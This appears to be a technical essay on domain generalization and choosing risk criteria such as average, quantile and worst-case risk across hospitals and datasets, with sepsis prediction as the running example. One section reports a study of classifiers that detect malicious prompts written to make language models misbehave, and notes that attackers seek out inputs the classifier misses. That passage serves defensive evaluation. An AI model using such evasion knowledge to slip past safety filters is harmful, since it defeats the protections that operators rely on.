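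Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognize a collapsed lung in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, and the model used the tube as a cue. The cue raises accuracy when positive test images also often show a tube, but it fails for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

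ERM can therefore score best on a benchmark without being robust. Nor can a benchmark with no harmful shift show that causal methods work. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend datasets built around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, and advise against averaging results across datasets.

This does not mean that harmful shifts are common. Developers built many of these benchmarks from real differences between hospitals, cameras or image sources, and accuracy on the line may be widespread because such differences are usually mild. Selecting only datasets without accuracy on the line would better test how predictors handle severe shifts, but it would remove the evidence about how often those shifts occur.

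### Failures inside a test domain

Even when models that are more accurate in the training domains are also more accurate on a new domain as a whole, they can be less accurate on some groups of cases within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. The method then looks for a subset of a given size on which accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy in the training domains. They checked the result by measuring the correlation on models that were not used to choose the subset.

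The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | New domain | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17 | hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | another image collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
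| Camelyon17 | hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | another camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The subsets are not just hard or mislabeled cases. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead chose the most frequently misclassified examples, the correlation was weak, and for random subsets it was strongly positive. Some subsets also have recognizable features. At the camera site, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones showed centered bobcats in daylight.

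For chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole new hospital system and −0.60 on the selected 77%. This can happen if better models gain a lot of accuracy on the other 23% and lose a little on the selected cases. For overall accuracy to rise, the average loss on the selected cases must be less than about 0.3 times the average gain on the others. The size of the subset therefore doesn't measure how harmful the failure is.

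These results describe variation within a domain and don't measure how often bad domains occur. In the new hospital system as a whole, the models that did better in training still tended to do better. The ranking would reverse at a hospital whose patients all resembled the selected cases, but the study doesn't estimate how likely such a hospital is. The method also searches for the least favorable subset, so its shares don't estimate how often a randomly chosen group of patients would be affected.

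### Standard training since 2020

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their 2020 benchmark, DomainBed, to show that carefully tuned ERM keeps up with specialized methods. They compared nine baseline algorithms on seven datasets under three ways of choosing a model's settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. A later collection, WILDS, added ten datasets with shifts from real use. Even methods that did well on artificial tasks still lost a lot of accuracy on these datasets.

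Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *ODP-Bench* that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) write in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* that existing methods do not consistently improve on it in standard benchmarks. Neither statement reports a new test, since both papers cite earlier comparisons, including DomainBed. More recent experiments on tabular data, by Nastl and Hardt and by Reddy and colleagues, also suggest that ERM is hard to beat.

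Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also show how much the kind of shift matters. Their method assumes that the target depends on the features and a hidden variable in the same way everywhere, but that the hidden variable's relation to the features may change. An adversary searches for the most damaging change of this kind, and the learner minimizes the resulting risk. On colored digits with the relation between color and label reversed, the method reached 76% accuracy, about the most that shape alone allows, while ERM, IRM, group DRO and V-REx fell to around 10%. On PACS and OfficeHome, two ordinary benchmarks with shifts between natural image styles, it was only competitive with the others.

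*OoD Bench* (Ye et al., 2022) had found a similar division between two kinds of shift, and it sorted benchmarks by which one dominates. Algorithms that did well on one kind had limitations on the other, so a ranking averaged over all datasets depends partly on the choice of datasets.

Most image models are pretrained on a large general collection of images before they train on a benchmark, so the benchmark's test domains may not be new to them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) reports that pretrained weights leak information about test domains that resemble the pretraining images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) finds that training examples from the supposedly new domains explain much of the performance of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. High accuracy on a benchmark can therefore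 reflect earlier exposure to the domain rather than a mild shift.

### How common severe shifts are

When a predictor moves between existing sources of similar data, the evidence favors using all the features. Nastl and Hardt tested predictors across real changes of domain in 16 tasks from several fields, and found none in which restricting a predictor to causes helped. They suggest this is because, if domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the most accurate predictor in one domain is also the most accurate in the others, and flexible models often come close to it. Small random changes to the whole distribution, as in the model of dense shifts, would also favor using all the features.

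However, 16 tasks are too few to rule out uncommon severe shifts. If each task were an independent random draw from the deployments that vendors face, finding no such shift in 16 draws would give a 95% upper confidence limit of 17% on their frequency. This limit is below most of the thresholds in the table at the start of this section, but above the 12.5% at which hedging against s = 25 becomes worthwhile on average. A vendor who cares most about the worst hospitals would hedge at much lower frequencies.

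The tasks are not a random sample either. Researchers choose datasets that are large, public and in a common format, and they discard or repair faulty columns before training. This probably removes some of the changes that would hurt a deployed predictor most, such as software faults. Nastl and Hardt themselves name two cases where earlier research suggests causal methods help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in a hospital that changes its clinical information system. But researchers also have a reason to publish striking failures, so examples such as the chest tube can make severe shifts seem more common than they are.

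A better estimate would require a random sample of real deployments, with the data each predictor actually receives and risks reported separately for each site. Until then, a vendor moving a predictor between similar sources can treat severe shifts as a minority of cases, but cannot reliably say whether they affect one deployment in ten or one in a thousand.

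## Whether the tail of the risk distribution can be estimated

A vendor does not know the upper tail of its predictor's risk distribution if it cannot tell whether severe shifts affect one deployment in ten or one in a thousand. The average, quantile and superquantile criteria assume that past and future domains are independent draws from the same distribution Q, so the training domains carry information about this tail. Under that assumption, we can calculate how many domains a vendor needs to estimate the tail.

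### One predictor, fixed in advance

Suppose the vendor measures the risk of a finished predictor in m new domains. The risk in a random domain is below the α-quantile with probability at most α, so all m risks are below it with probability at most α^m. The largest observed risk therefore reaches the α-quantile with probability at least 1 − α^m.

| Level α | Domains needed for 95% confidence | Confidence with 2 domains | With 5 domains | With 100 domains |
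|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 29 | 19% | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 299 | 2% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10% |

ColoredMNIST has two training domains, and the DomainBed datasets have three to five once one domain is held out. These are too few to support a claim about the worst tenth of domains. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, which would be enough at α = 0.9 and nearly enough at α = 0.99.

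The largest of 29 risks is a safe but loose bound on the 0.9-quantile. In the running example with log-normal s, the predictor with b = 0.36 has a 0.9-quantile of 1.29, while its largest risk in 29 hospitals is typically about 1.75. With 100 hospitals, the vendor can instead use the fifth-largest risk, which is typically about 1.51.

The calculation also assumes that the vendor knows the risk in each domain exactly. The causal predictor has a risk of 2 in every hospital, but with 100 patients per hospital, the largest of 29 estimates would be about 2.6. Adding hospitals does not remove this error. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) similarly concludes that, for learning in general, every domain must supply a minimum amount of data, however many domains there are.

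### Choosing among many predictors

A learner compares many predictors on the same domains and keeps the one that looks best, which may only have been lucky. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 candidates, each of which fails in a different 20% of hospitals. With ten training hospitals, about 107 will show no failures. The vendor needs 94 training hospitals at α = 0.9, and 986 at α = 0.99, for the bound to hold for all 1,000 candidates at once with 95% confidence.

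A class of neural networks can contain infinitely many predictors, so their number is the wrong measure of the class's complexity. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) replaces it with the *domain shattering dimension*. A group of domains is shattered if, for every way of splitting it in two, some allowed predictor has an error clearly below a target level in every domain of one part and above the target in every domain of the other. The dimension d is the size of the largest shattered group. When d is high, success in the training domains is weak evidence of success in the others.

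If some allowed predictor is comfortably below the target error in every domain, a learner can minimize the highest error over n training domains, and the resulting predictor misses the target in a share of new domains of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension. A nearly matching lower bound holds for a slightly larger family of domains. If d is 10, a failure share of 10% takes on the order of 100 training domains, and a share of 1% takes on the order of 1,000. The dimension can be as low as 1 when all domains are similar. A worst-case algorithm can therefore serve a quantile goal, since the guarantee covers most new domains rather than all of them.

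The bound that Eastwood and colleagues prove for quantile risk minimization is far weaker in practice. Even with unlimited patients per hospital, no smoothing bias and the least flexible class of predictors, their formula requires about 130,000 domains to keep the error in the promised share within five percentage points with 95% confidence. A standard inequality for a single fixed predictor requires 738. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for any dataset in their experiments, although the method itself may need fewer domains, since the large number partly reflects a loose proof.

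### Where the estimated tail comes from

With few domains, the assumed shape of the risk distribution determines the estimated tail. The table shows three shapes fitted to the training hospitals with s = 1, 2 and 4.

| Fitted shape | 0.9-quantile of s | 0.99-quantile | 0.999-quantile | Best b at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 4.29 | 5.89 | 7.05 | 0.22 |
| Gaussian kernels, default bandwidth | 4.75 | 6.45 | 7.57 | 0.21 |
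| Log-normal | 4.86 | 10.03 | 17.03 | 0.11 |

The three distribution shapes give similar quantiles at α = 0.9, but at α = 0.999 the log-normal quantile is more than twice the other two. Data from three hospitals are not enough to determine which shape is right. A vendor who sets α = 0.999 is asking for more caution, but has no grounds for promising success in 999 out of 1,000 hospitals.

Eastwood and colleagues concede that with few domains α still controls how conservative the predictor is, but has a less precise interpretation. In their DomainBed experiments they tuned α like any other hyperparameter, drawing it at random between 0.5 and 0.99. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) goes further and calls estimates of the risk over Q uninformative for a practical number of training domains. This claim is too strong for the average risk when domains differ little,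 but it is right for high quantiles.

### Domains that are not independent draws

Even a large number of domains can give a misleading estimate of the tail if they are not drawn independently from the distribution that will produce future domains. Eastwood and colleagues therefore propose training on 100 randomly chosen US hospitals.

Random sampling solves more of the problem than Eastwood and colleagues claim. If the vendor samples at random from a fixed list of hospitals and limits its guarantee to that list, shared funders and service providers do not invalidate the guarantee, because the random sampling makes the draws independent. For a predictor fixed in advance, the largest risk among 100 sampled hospitals is, with 95% confidence, an upper bound on the risk at 97% or more of the hospitals on the list. If the vendor also needs the sample for training, it could train on 70 hospitals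 and hold back 30, just enough for a guarantee at α = 0.9. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the process may be expensive and slow, and that new hospitals could undermine it.

If hospitals are not sampled randomly, dependence between them can greatly reduce the information in the data. Suppose a vendor has data from 30 hospitals in six networks, and each network sets one ordering policy that determines s for all its members. The vendor then has only six independent values of s, and the chance that the largest reaches the 0.9-quantile is 47%, compared with 96% for 30 independent values. Most of the published Epic results come from one network, so they have this weakness.

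Dependence between hospitals also makes a promised probability of success ambiguous. If a national guideline can alter antibiotic orders everywhere, a 90% chance of success may mean that the predictor works in nine out of ten hospitals every year, or that it works in every hospital in nine years out of ten and in none in the tenth. The vendor needs data from many years to tell these apart, and ten years of records give only ten years to compare, even if they come from 1,000 hospitals.

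Gradual drift increases the failure rate by the largest factor in the far tail, although a more cautious promise still fails in fewer hospitals. Suppose s follows the log-normal distribution when the vendor makes its promise, and then rises by 65% in every hospital. The share of hospitals above the old 0.9-quantile more than doubles, from 10% to 22%, and the share above the old 0.99-quantile more than triples, from 1% to 3.4%.

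Failures can also become more common if someone picks difficult test domains, as may have happened with the harder test cameras in iWildCam. If they become c times as common as under Q, the failure share rises from 1 − α to c(1 − α). A superquantile allows for such reweighting up to a limit, but no reweighting can cover a kind of domain that had no chance of entering the training data. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) addresses such a case, in which rural hospitals with little data must rely on models from large medical centers.

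### Does a distribution over domains collapse?

A different objection would apply even if a vendor had unlimited domains. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* draws on the statistician Peter Walley, who argued that a precise distribution over probability distributions reduces to a single distribution. The paper concludes that assuming a distribution over domains is equivalent to assuming that all data come from one distribution, the assumption domain generalization was meant to relax.

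Walley's theory defines probabilities through betting behavior. *Lower Desirability Functions* (de Cooman, 1999) explains it with uncertain rewards, called gambles. A person has a highest price at which they would buy a gamble and a lowest price at which they would sell it. The two prices may differ when the person has little information, and the gap expresses their ignorance. If the person has a precise probability distribution, both prices equal the expected reward, which is the gamble's fair price. If they don't know which distribution is correct but have a precise probability for each candidate, the fair price is the average of the candidates' fair prices, which is the expected reward under the mixture of the candidates. The gap therefore disappears, and the person bets as if the mixture were the true distribution.

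For average risk, the argument is correct. Let P̄ be the distribution of patients we get by drawing a hospital from Q and then a patient from that hospital. The expected risk over hospitals equals the expected loss under P̄, as Dwork and colleagues also observe in their paper on the number of domains. But the training data are not an ordinary sample from P̄. Ten thousand patients from each of three hospitals give only three draws from Q, so the usual error bounds for 30,000 independent patients do not apply.

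For a quantile across domains, the argument fails, because P̄ does not record which patients share a hospital. Suppose the noise in X2 has variance 1 for 90% of patients and 31 for the other 10%. In one country, every hospital treats both kinds of patient in these proportions. In another, each hospital treats only one kind. Both countries have the same P̄, but the criteria choose different weights for X2:

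| Criterion | b if every hospital has both kinds | b if each hospital has one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9-quantile | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.95-quantile | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.9-superquantile | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Q therefore contains information that the mixture loses. A single distribution can keep that information if it describes many patients from the same hospital together instead of one patient at a time. *Do we need second-order probabilities?* (2008) similarly shows how to eliminate second-order probabilities for repeatable events without losing information, although the result is somewhat less cognitively realistic.

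Walley's argument still supports the narrower criticism that a precise Q treats the vendor's ignorance about future hospitals as if it were known variation between them. Quantiles reflect that variation but not doubts about Q itself.

### Whether a quantile preference is coherent

Expected-utility theory gives the vendor no reason to care how losses cluster if total harm is simply the sum of the harm to individual patients. But the theory also allows harm to depend on a hospital's overall risk, for instance because doctors stop using a model that is wrong too often. If a hospital suffers a fixed harm whenever its risk exceeds some level t, minimizing expected harm means minimizing the share of hospitals above t. The vendor can then coherently care about clustering, because it affects that share.

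Quantile risk minimization fixes the share of hospitals where risk may exceed a threshold t and minimizes t, which can violate the independence axiom. Suppose predictor A has a risk of 1 in 92% of hospitals and 10 in the other 8%, while B has a risk of 2 everywhere. The 0.9-quantile is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule chooses A. Now suppose 5% of hospitals will be of a new kind, where both predictors have a risk of 20, and the rest keep their original proportions. A's risk is then above 1 in 12.6% of hospitals, so its 0.9-quantile rises to 10, while B's remains 2. The rule switches to B, although the two predictors do equally badly in the added hospitals.

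By the standards of expected utility, the quantile and superquantile rules are both incoherent. Minimizing tilted risk is coherent because it is equivalent to minimizing expected exponential harm. A vendor who wants coherence can still account for bad hospitals by fixing the unacceptable risk level t instead of the share α. The vendor must still estimate how often risk exceeds t, which takes as many domains as before.

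### Sets of probabilities

Walley's alternative is to use a set of distributions when no single one is justified. If the set is closed and convex, it is called a *credal set*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) explains the axiomatic basis for using such sets. Savage's axioms for someone who can rank every pair of options lead to a single distribution, while similar axioms for someone who can rank only some pairs lead to a convex set.

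One predictor is then at least as good as another only if its expected loss is no higher under every distribution in the set. Suppose the vendor is sure only that s lies between 1 and 4. The predictor with b = 1/3 beats the causal predictor at both ends of this range, so the vendor can reject the causal predictor without assigning probabilities to values of s. But every b between 1/3 and 2/3 is best for some s in the range, so this comparison doesn't rank these predictors, and the vendor needs a further rule, such as minimax risk or minimax regret, to pick one.

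Learning from evidence is also difficult with credal sets. If the set contains every possible belief about the share of noisy hospitals, it still allows almost any probability for the next hospital after 100 quiet ones, because some of those beliefs initially put nearly all their probability on most hospitals being noisy. *Representing credal imprecision* uses this kind of failure to argue for hierarchical models, which put a precise distribution over the unknown share. If all shares are equally likely at first, such a model gives a probability of 1/102 that the next hospital is noisy. That figure depends on the starting distribution, but it does change with the evidence.

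New information can widen the range of probabilities, an effect called *dilation*. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with a fair coin and a second coin of unknown bias. Before any toss, the probability that the two coins match is exactly one half. After the fair coin lands heads, the probability of a match equals the second coin's unknown probability of heads, which may be anything from 0 to 1. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also points out that a single outlying distribution can disproportionately stretch a set built from observed domains.

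### Choosing a set instead of a probability

The minimax rule requires no probabilities, so worst-case risk avoids all these estimates, but its users still have to decide which domains to leave out. Complete ignorance corresponds to what de Cooman calls the vacuous model, under which a person accepts only transactions that are sure not to lose. A vendor that ignorant could not justify relying on X2, and if the mechanism for Y might also change, it could not justify the causal predictor either.

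*Rural Readiness* tries to set the boundary using the observed domains. Dwork and colleagues assume no distribution over domains and no relation between old and new ones. They note that an absolute guarantee is then impossible, because the observed domains might all be identical and the new one very different. They therefore give a relative guarantee. They exclude every predictor whose error exceeds some threshold in at least one observed domain. In any new domain, the learned predictor must do at least as well as the worst remaining predictor, apart from a small allowance.

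The same idea applies to the running example, with predictors of the form (1 − b)·X1 + b·X2 that are kept only if their risk is at most 2 in every observed hospital. If all observed hospitals have s = 1, every b from 0 to 4/3 is kept, and the worst of these predictors has a risk of 44.7 in a new hospital with s = 25. Observing one more hospital with s = 10 rules out every b above 1/3 and lowers this worst risk to 3.67. The guarantee therefore improves with the variety of the observed domains, not just with their number. But it doesn't predict the risk in a new hospital, which depends on that hospital's own s.

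Dwork and colleagues also study a relaxed version in which a predictor needs to pass in only 99% of the observed domains instead of all of them. The total number of labeled examples needed then no longer grows with the number of domains. If the domains are drawn from a distribution Q, however, the relaxation does not reduce the number of domains needed, which must still grow with the domain shattering dimension.

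A vendor who wants an absolute bound must therefore get it from outside the data. In the running example, planning for s ≤ 10 gives the same predictor as minimizing a quantile at which s equals 10, but the minimax vendor does not have to specify how many hospitals have s above 10. Sometimes the vendor has a good reason for the bound, such as a known limit on a measuring device's error. Without such a reason, choosing 10 is a guess about the same tail that the quantile vendor cannot estimate.

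## Which criterion fits which deployment, and who should choose

The share of domains with very high risk is hard to estimate. Its effect on which predictor is best ranges from negligible to decisive across deployments, depending largely on who bears the losses, whether harm rises sharply at some level of risk, whether someone deliberately chooses the shift, and whether people notice a failure and have a fallback.

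### Whose losses add up

Wong and colleagues report figures from Epic showing that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model in August 2025. For Epic, good results at most of these hospitals can outweigh a bad result at one, but patients at that hospital don't benefit from the good results elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in external validations of the original model, AUROC ranged from 0.47, which is slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

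If a hospital cannot tell in advance where it will fall in the risk distribution, its expected risk equals the average over all hospitals. As long as harm is proportional to risk, the hospital and the vendor both want the predictor with the lowest average risk, and the hospital has no reason to be more cautious. Their interests diverge when a very bad result does disproportionate harm at the hospital but the vendor loses only one customer among many.

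### Failures with a fixed cost

The burden of false sepsis alerts can differ widely between health systems. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each system so that the new model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. To find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, staff would have to check 69 alerts in Michigan, 60 in Oregon, 43 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 24 at Emory in Atlanta. These counts include repeated alerts for the same patient, which a hospital can suppress.

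Suppose staff stop reading alerts when fewer than one in 50 is right. The model would then be useless in Michigan and Oregon, however small the shortfall, but would keep its value in Cleveland and Atlanta. The mean across the four sites is 49 alerts per correct one, so the model would pass if judged by the mean.

A calculation on the running example shows how much caution such a jump justifies. Suppose log s has a standard normal distribution and a hospital fails if its risk exceeds 3, which is 1.5 times the causal predictor's risk. A failure adds harm equivalent to K units of risk to the risk itself.

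| Predictor | b | Mean risk | Hospitals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.56% |
| 0.9-quantile | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.23% |
| 0.99-quantile | 0.16 | 1.44 | 0.002% |
| Causal | 0 | 2.00 | none |

Over 731 hospitals, switching from the average-risk predictor to the 0.9-quantile predictor adds about 97 units of risk in total and prevents about 10 failures. The switch is therefore worthwhile if K, the harm from one failure, exceeds about 10 units of risk. This threshold is the same for a single hospital as for the vendor, because the number of hospitals cancels out, but K may be small for the vendor and large for the hospital.

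Switching from the 0.9-quantile predictor to the causal one adds 0.96 to the mean risk and prevents the remaining 0.23% of failures, which is worthwhile only if K is above about 420. However, the 0.99-quantile predictor beats both when K is between about 180 and 26,000, so the causal predictor is the best of the three only when K is above about 26,000.

A vendor who can pick any weight would choose b = 0.45 at K = 10, about 0.3 at K = 100 and about 0.2 at K = 1,000. For this distribution, the vendor would not choose b = 0 at any finite K, because a very small b lowers the mean risk by about 4b, while the failure rate it causes shrinks faster than any power of b.

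These break-even points depend heavily on the tail of s. If log s has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the average-risk predictor from the table fails in 7.5% of hospitals and the 0.9-quantile predictor in 2.9%. The 0.9-quantile predictor now also has the lower mean risk, 1.22 against 1.33. The causal predictor beats the 0.9-quantile predictor once K exceeds about 27, down from 420.

The choice also depends on what level of risk counts as failure, because a cautious predictor helps only if its own risk is acceptable. If any risk above 1.9 is a failure, the cautious causal predictor fails in every hospital, while the 0.9-quantile predictor fails in 1.7% of hospitals under the original distribution.

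### Shifts that someone chooses

In the sepsis example, nobody deliberately makes the hospitals differ, but security applications can face deliberate changes in their inputs. Companies use classifiers to flag malicious prompts, meaning inputs written to make a language model misbehave, and the people who write these prompts look for ones the classifier misses.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested such classifiers on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. The main one was a linear classifier that uses the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, treating two nearly identical datasets as one. With three other language models, it fell from at least 0.998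 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

The cause is similar to the one in the pneumonia example, where the network recognized hospitals. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so identifying one of these datasets is enough to classify its prompts. Another linear classifier identified the dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. Accuracy also dropped on one evenly mixed dataset, from 94.5% when the training data included that dataset to 69.1% when they did not.

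Even the pooled figure of 0.912 would not show a security team how poorly the linear classifier did on some of the sources that matter most. Its accuracy on unseen datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with an average of 94% over the five harmless datasets and 73% over the six malicious ones. It missed more than half of the prompts in one malicious dataset.

The same results show that the criterion can affect which classifier to choose. Fomin also trained a small neural network on the activations.

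| Accuracy on unseen datasets | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the 17 datasets | 80.6% | 79.7% |
| Lowest | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Second lowest | 55.8% | 45.6% |
| Third lowest | 63.1% | 45.8% |

If risk is the error rate, the average and the 0.9-quantile both favor the linear classifier. Worst-case risk favors the neural network because of a two-point difference on a dataset of 400 prompts, which could easily be due to chance. The neural network's accuracy is below 50% on three datasets, while the linear classifier's is below 50% on only one. A team that wants protection against its weakest sources would do better here with a superquantile than with worst-case risk.

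A quantile is a poor guide when an opponent chooses the data, because it leaves out the worst datasets, which are the ones an opponent would pick. An average is also unreliable in this case, because the frequencies behind it change once people learn what the classifier misses. Harmless users have no reason to seek out the classifier's mistakes, so a team could limit the average false alarm rate over ordinary traffic and the highest miss rate over all known malicious sources.

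That would still not be a guarantee. Fomin stresses that holding out datasets tests performance under a fixed shift, not resistance to people who adapt. The datasets are also not a random sample of what deployed systems receive. Seven standard training remedies, including adversarial training and several ways of reweighting the data, did not close the gap, changing the overall result on unseen datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points.

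### Noticing a failure and falling back

More risk is acceptable in a predictor if someone will catch its failures. With sepsis alerts, doctors can do this because they also look for sepsis themselves. If the alert threshold flags 60% of cases, doctors have to catch the other 40%. Wong and colleagues compared the model's alerts with the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Among the cases the model flagged, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan. A hospital where the model fails loses this lead and has to rely on its doctors.

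In the running example, a fallback lowers K. Suppose a year-long failure amounts to 100 units of risk, accumulated evenly. If the hospital notices after a month and switches the predictor off, the failure amounts to about 8 units, which is below the break-even point of 10, so the average-risk predictor is again better than the 0.9-quantile one. If nobody notices for a year, the 0.9-quantile predictor is clearly better.

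Hospitals do not always notice when a model performs poorly, as Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. Even after several external validations had found that Epic's original model performed poorly, more than 100 organizations were still using it in August 2025. A vendor that counts on its customers to catch failures should therefore check that they measure the model's accuracy and are prepared to switch the model off.

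The fallback can also be a better model, tuned on local records. If a hospital must first spend a year collecting those records, its excess risk during that year is the difference between the shared predictor's risk and the tuned model's. This difference is approximately the shared predictor's regret, so worst-case regret suits a predictor used only until local tuning. It suits a permanent predictor less well, because a predictor can have low regret and still have high risk.

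### Leaving the level to the operator

The right level of caution depends on facts about each site that the vendor may not know when it trains the model. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* gives the example of an engineer who trains a model for medical software on data from hospitals across Europe, without knowing whether doctors will use it in Europe or elsewhere, or how cautious they want to be. The paper proposes letting the *operator*, the person who uses the model, choose the level of caution at deployment.

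Its network computes a prediction h(x, λ) from the features x and a level λ between 0 and 1. Extra layers rescale the network's internal features according to λ, so one set of trained parameters contains a range of predictors. The network is trained to minimize, at each λ, the λ-superquantile of risk over the training domains. This superquantile equals the average risk at λ = 0 and approaches the highest risk as λ approaches 1. In the running example with log-normal s, an ideal network would use b = 0.55 at λ = 0, 0.42 at λ = 0.5 and 0.24 at λ = 0.9, and b would approach 0 as λ approached 1.

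Setting a separate weight for each training domain could give operators more freedom. The paper rejects this because such weights are hard to interpret, and operators might put the most weight on the easiest domains.

Training has to serve all levels at once. One option is to draw λ at random in each step from a fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. A perfectly flexible network would then learn the best predictor for every level. A real network has to compromise between levels, and the fixed distribution would decide which levels come first. The paper's method, *imprecise risk optimization*, instead chooses a new distribution over λ in each step:

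1. For a sample of levels, compute the gradient of the superquantile, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest.
2. Find the distribution over levels for which the average gradient is shortest.
3. Move the parameters a small distance against that average gradient.

Unless the shortest weighted average of the levels' gradients is zero, a small enough step against it improves every level. For example, if two levels have gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1), their plain average is (1.5, 1). A small step against this average lowers the objective at the first level but raises it at the second, because its inner product with (−1, 1) is negative, −0.5. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the shortest average, (0, 1). Its inner product with each gradient is 1, so a small step against it lowers both objectives. If the shortest average is zero, no small step from the current point can improve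 all levels at once.

The theory fits the method only loosely. In the proof, the learner can search over all distributions of λ, but in practice it searches only the beta family, a two-parameter set of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The paper also bounds the operator's excess risk at a level unknown during training, but this bound assumes that the overall score is linear in the domains' risks, which a superquantile generally is not. It applies to the training domains, not to new ones.

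### Simulated data and bike rentals

In the experiment with simulated domains where Y was close to X or to −X, the adjustable network trained with imprecise risk optimization had a much smaller largest shortfall (0.87) than predictors trained for one level. Other adjustable networks, trained with λ drawn from a fixed distribution, are a fairer comparison. In that comparison, the largest shortfall was 0.56 for imprecise risk optimization, 0.94 for a uniform distribution, and between 1.57 and 1.79 for distributions that favored high or middling levels. The uniform network and the one that favored high levels did better than imprecise risk optimization at the most cautious settings. Because the result for imprecise risk optimization varied between the two comparisons, its lead of 0.38 over the uniform network may depend on details of the set-up.

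The experiment on real data used 17,379 hourly records to predict the number of bike rentals from the weather. The training domains were the four seasons of one year, and the test domains were those of the next. The largest shortfall was 0.42 for the new method, 0.72 for the adjustable network with uniform λ, 0.66 for a predictor trained for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained for the average.

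At high levels, the adjustable network beat predictors trained for those specific levels. According to the paper, this is because training for a high superquantile uses only data from the hardest domains, while the adjustable network also learns from the others. This is an advantage when there are few domains. But with four domains, every level above 0.75 refers to the worst season alone, so the experiment cannot test small differences in caution.

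### An operator who knows the domain

The results on colored digits look the most impressive. In seven of the ten training domains, between 1% and 14% of red digits belonged to the high class. In the other three, the shares were 58%, 70% and 99%. The table shows accuracy in three of the eleven test domains.

| Method | 0% of red digits high | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
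| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 72.7% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| EQRM | 67.8% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Adjustable network | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The adjustable network is close to the best in the first two columns and ahead of IRM and V-REx in the third. However, it used λ = 0 in domains that resembled most of the training domains and λ near 1 in the others, while every other method had to use one predictor for all domains. To match these results, an operator must know which kind of domain they are in.

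An operator who knows the test domain could do as well with ordinary predictors. If the operator uses a predictor trained with ERM in the four test domains where at most 30% of red digits are high, and one trained with EQRM in the other seven, the mean accuracy over all eleven is 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for the adjustable network. So the gain on this dataset comes from knowing the domain, and a vendor could offer a few separately trained predictors instead of the adjustable network.

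An operator who guesses the setting may do worse than one who has no setting to choose. Suppose the 0% and 100% domains are equally common, and that with the wrong setting the network does as well as V-REx in the 0% domain and as well as ERM in the 100% domain. The operator must then choose the right setting more than about 62% of the time to beat V-REx, which needs no setting.

An adjustable network also cannot provide a predictor that training on the available domains does not favor. On the standard version of the dataset, which has two similar training domains and a reversed test domain, its accuracy at λ = 1 was 28.4%, about the same as ERM. Adding a variance penalty like the one in V-REx raised it to 71.4%. The vendor had to add that penalty during training, so an operator could not have fixed the problem at deployment.

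### What the level mixes together

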